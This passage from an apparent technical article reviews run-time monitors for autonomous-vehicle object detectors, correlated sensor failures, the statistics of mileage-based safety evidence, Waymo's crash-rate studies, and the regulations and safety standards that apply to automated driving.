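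At 25 metres a second, a car travels 26 metres during the longer delay. The slowest version also could not have kept up with the camera, because it needed 75 milliseconds per image and the camera delivered one every 50. The faster monitor needed only about 2 milliseconds. The low number of false alarms is limited evidence of a low false alarm rate, since even zero in 108 runs is compatible with a rate of one in every 36 approaches. Rain was also the only change the monitor had to detect.

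In a second experiment, lines painted on the road misled a network that steers a car. The monitor raised an alarm in all 105 runs, but the car crashed in only 69 of them. Unfamiliar images are often harmless, and a monitor that checks only the image can't distinguish the dangerous ones. *Detecting Adversarial Examples in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems using Variational Autoencoder for Regression* (Cai, Li and Koutsoukos, 2020), a follow-up, therefore makes the monitor also use the estimated distance. This monitor is meant to detect images that an attacker has altered slightly to make a nearby car seem 100 metres away.

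### Predicting misses directly

Newer monitors try to predict whether the detector has missed something. Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, compare the internal values of the detector YOLOv8 with those of DINO, a general-purpose image network. They train a monitor on images where YOLOv8 found everyone and images where it missed someone, so that the two networks' descriptions of an image disagree when a miss is likely. On everyday photographs, YOLOv8 found 64.3% of the people overall and 84.5% of those in photographs that the monitor accepted.

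Three standard methods for recognising unfamiliar images raised this figure only to about 65%, which suggests that most misses happen in images that look ordinary. The new monitor was much less useful in bad weather. In rain, snow or fog, YOLOv8 found only 71.4% of the people in images the monitor accepted as safe, compared with 68.3% in images accepted by the best standard method.

*TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) tests a monitor for a laser-based detector on recorded drives from nuScenes. The monitor uses summaries of the detector's internal values over several frames to predict whether the detector has missed a road user in a corridor 50 metres long and 11 metres wide ahead of the car. The detector missed at least one road user in this corridor in 15% of the frames.

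| Share of failures caught | False alarms among good frames | Per 1,000 frames: correct alarms | Per 1,000 frames: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 24% | 76 | 202 |
| 95% | 76% | 145 | 643 |

A car that handed over to its fallback at every alarm would have to spend nearly four fifths of its time in fallback to catch 95% of the failures. Using several frames did help, since a comparable single-frame monitor raised false alarms on 82% of good frames. The detector's own confidence scores did worse than chance, probably because frames with misses tend to contain more objects and therefore have higher top scores. Yatbaz and colleagues offer the monitor as a low-overhead extra signal and don't claim that it could ensure safety alone. Some of the failures it is meant to detect would be harmless, because any missed road user in the corridor counts as a failure, even one the car would never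 come close to.

### What a monitor cannot see

A monitor has access to the sensor data and the network's internal values, but not to the true scene. If the detector misses a pedestrian in a dark coat against a dark hedge, the image is still familiar, the detector's output is still plausible, and the car has no conflicting data to reveal the error. The consistency checks on detector output have the same limitation.

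Perception contracts don't remove the difficulty of checking assumptions on the road. When the run-time correction by Miao and colleagues failed in 12 scenarios, they found the reason in the simulator's logs, which contained the true positions. A car on a real road has no such log, so it can't directly detect that an error has exceeded the assumed bound. Other conditions can be observed only when it may be too late to respond. The car can't confirm how hard it can brake on a patch of road until it brakes hard there, and it can't observe that the driver ahead is about to swerve.

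Slow changes are also hard to detect. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) recommends monitoring the data over several time scales, because a monitor tuned to a sudden failure of the lights may not detect a gradual drift. For example, if a camera lens gets slightly dirtier every week, no single day's images look unusual compared with the previous day's.

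### How much a second sensor helps

If a camera misses 5% of obstacles, a radar misses 2%, and the misses are independent, both miss the same obstacle 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.1% of the time. But if heavy spray blinds both sensors 1% of the time, they both miss at least 1% of obstacles, ten times as many, even though their individual miss rates are still 5% and 2%. Improving the camera in clear weather would barely change the joint miss rate.

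The benefit also depends on how the car combines the sensors. If it brakes when either sensor detects an obstacle, it also brakes for each sensor's false detections. If it brakes only when both detect one, it brakes for fewer false detections but fails to react to 5% + 2% − 0.1% = 6.9% of obstacles, which is worse than using the camera alone.

Evidence from software casts doubt on the assumption of independence. In a 1986 experiment, Knight and Leveson had 27 people write the same program separately and ran each version on a million test cases. Versions failed on the same cases far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, partly because different people made mistakes on the same difficult inputs. Bansal and colleagues note in *Perception Simplex* that copies of one system share its design faults and that the usual remedy is to use different algorithms or sensors,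 but they don't measure how often different sensors fail together.

Different sensors can also feed the same software, and if that software fails, it fails for all of them at once. This happened in Tempe. BEVFusion's 16-second miss also happened even though it combines laser and camera data.

Engineers therefore have to measure how often the camera and radar miss the same obstacle. To show with 95% confidence that this happens with fewer than 0.1% of obstacles, they would need about 3,000 independent obstacles, none of them missed by both sensors. The sample would have to include spray, fog and low sun in realistic proportions.

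### How many miles are enough

The figure of 3,000 comes from the rule that, after n trials without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure probability per trial is about 3/n. If each trial fails with probability p, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when n × p is about 3.

Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied this to road deaths in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American drivers had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. An autonomous fleet would have to drive 3 / 0.0000000109, or about 275 million miles, without a death to show that it is no worse. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years. If one death occurred, the requirement would rise to about 435 million miles.

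The calculation also assumes that the detector and the driving conditions stay the same. A new version of the detector could behave differently, so miles driven with the old version are weaker evidence about it. Similarly, 275 million miles on dry, empty motorways would be weak evidence about safety on city streets in the rain. Injuries are far more common than deaths, though, so a fleet can provide evidence about injury rates much sooner.

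### Crash records of driverless fleets

The most detailed published record comes from Waymo, which runs driverless taxis. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) compared Waymo's crash rates over 56.7 million driverless miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin with human crash rates in the same areas. They estimated the human rates from police-reported crashes and public mileage data, adjusted for the parts of each city where Waymo drives. Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes with a serious or fatal injury (95% interval: 39% to 99%) and 92% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians.

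These differences are large and unlikely to be due to chance. But the researchers work for Waymo, and the comparison depends on their estimate of how many human crashes go unreported. It also leaves out motorways. A study by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re (2024) avoided the problem of unreported crashes by counting liability claims. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers in the same areas. Claims depend partly on who was at fault, so they don't measure safety in quite the same way as crashes do.

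Neither study can settle whether the cars cause fewer deaths than human drivers. At the rate Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would cause only about 0.6 deaths in 56.7 million miles, so a record with none would be unremarkable. Both studies also cover only one company's cars, which have laser scanners, radars, cameras, detailed maps and remote support. The results aren't evidence for a driver-assistance system that relies on one camera, and they don't measure how much of the benefit comes from the detector rather than from cautious driving.

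### What rules and standards accept

The US rule on automatic emergency braking, Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127, sets requirements for the whole vehicle, which are checked on a test track. As issued in 2024, it requires a car traveling at up to 50 miles an hour to brake on its own and stop without touching a stationary vehicle. If the driver brakes too weakly, the car must do the same from up to 62. The deadline in that version is September 2029 for most new cars. The tests also cover pedestrians, in daylight and darkness, and phantom braking, using a steel plate on the road and a gap between two parked cars. The rule sets no minimum recall or precision for the detector, so a car could pass and still fail to detect a pedestrian dressed differently from those in the tests.

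UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping, contains a requirement much closer to a formal one. In its original 2020 version, the car must avoid hitting a slower vehicle that cuts in if the time to collision is more than

closing speed / (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s,

provided that the other vehicle's sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds. At a closing speed of 10 metres a second, this gives 1.18 seconds. The formula describes a car that reacts within 0.35 seconds and then brakes at 6 m/s². Authorities check compliance with tests and an audit of the manufacturer's documents, so a mathematical proof isn't necessary. The UN's 2026 text for a broader regulation on automated driving systems relies on a safety case, an audit of how the manufacturer manages safety, tests on tracks and roads, and reports from cars in use.

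A safety case is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe, with evidence for each claim. Three standards describe much of what should go into one:

- ISO 21448 (2022) deals with harm that occurs although nothing has broken, such as a detector missing a pedestrian. It has engineers reduce the known hazardous scenarios, search for unknown ones and argue that the remaining risk is acceptable.
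- ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) covers machine learning in road vehicles, including safety requirements for the learned component, the choice of training data, testing, and monitoring after release.
- UL 4600 specifies what the safety case for an autonomous product must address and requires an independent assessment. It doesn't prescribe a particular technology or a pass mark for driving performance.

None of these rules and standards requires a formal proof that the car is safe. The older ISO 26262, which covers faults in vehicle electronics, recommends formal verification of software units at its two highest risk levels, but only as one method among several. A manufacturer can still use a proof as evidence in a safety case, and an assessor should then examine its assumptions.

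UL 4600 also requires manufacturers to track indicators of whether the claims in the safety case remain true in service. For example, if a braking proof assumes distance errors below 2 metres, the operator could compare camera estimates with laser measurements after each trip and count how often they differ by more than that. This wouldn't help the car during the trip, but it could show within weeks that the assumption fails in fog. The operator could then keep the fleet off foggy roads until engineers had corrected the detector or the proof.
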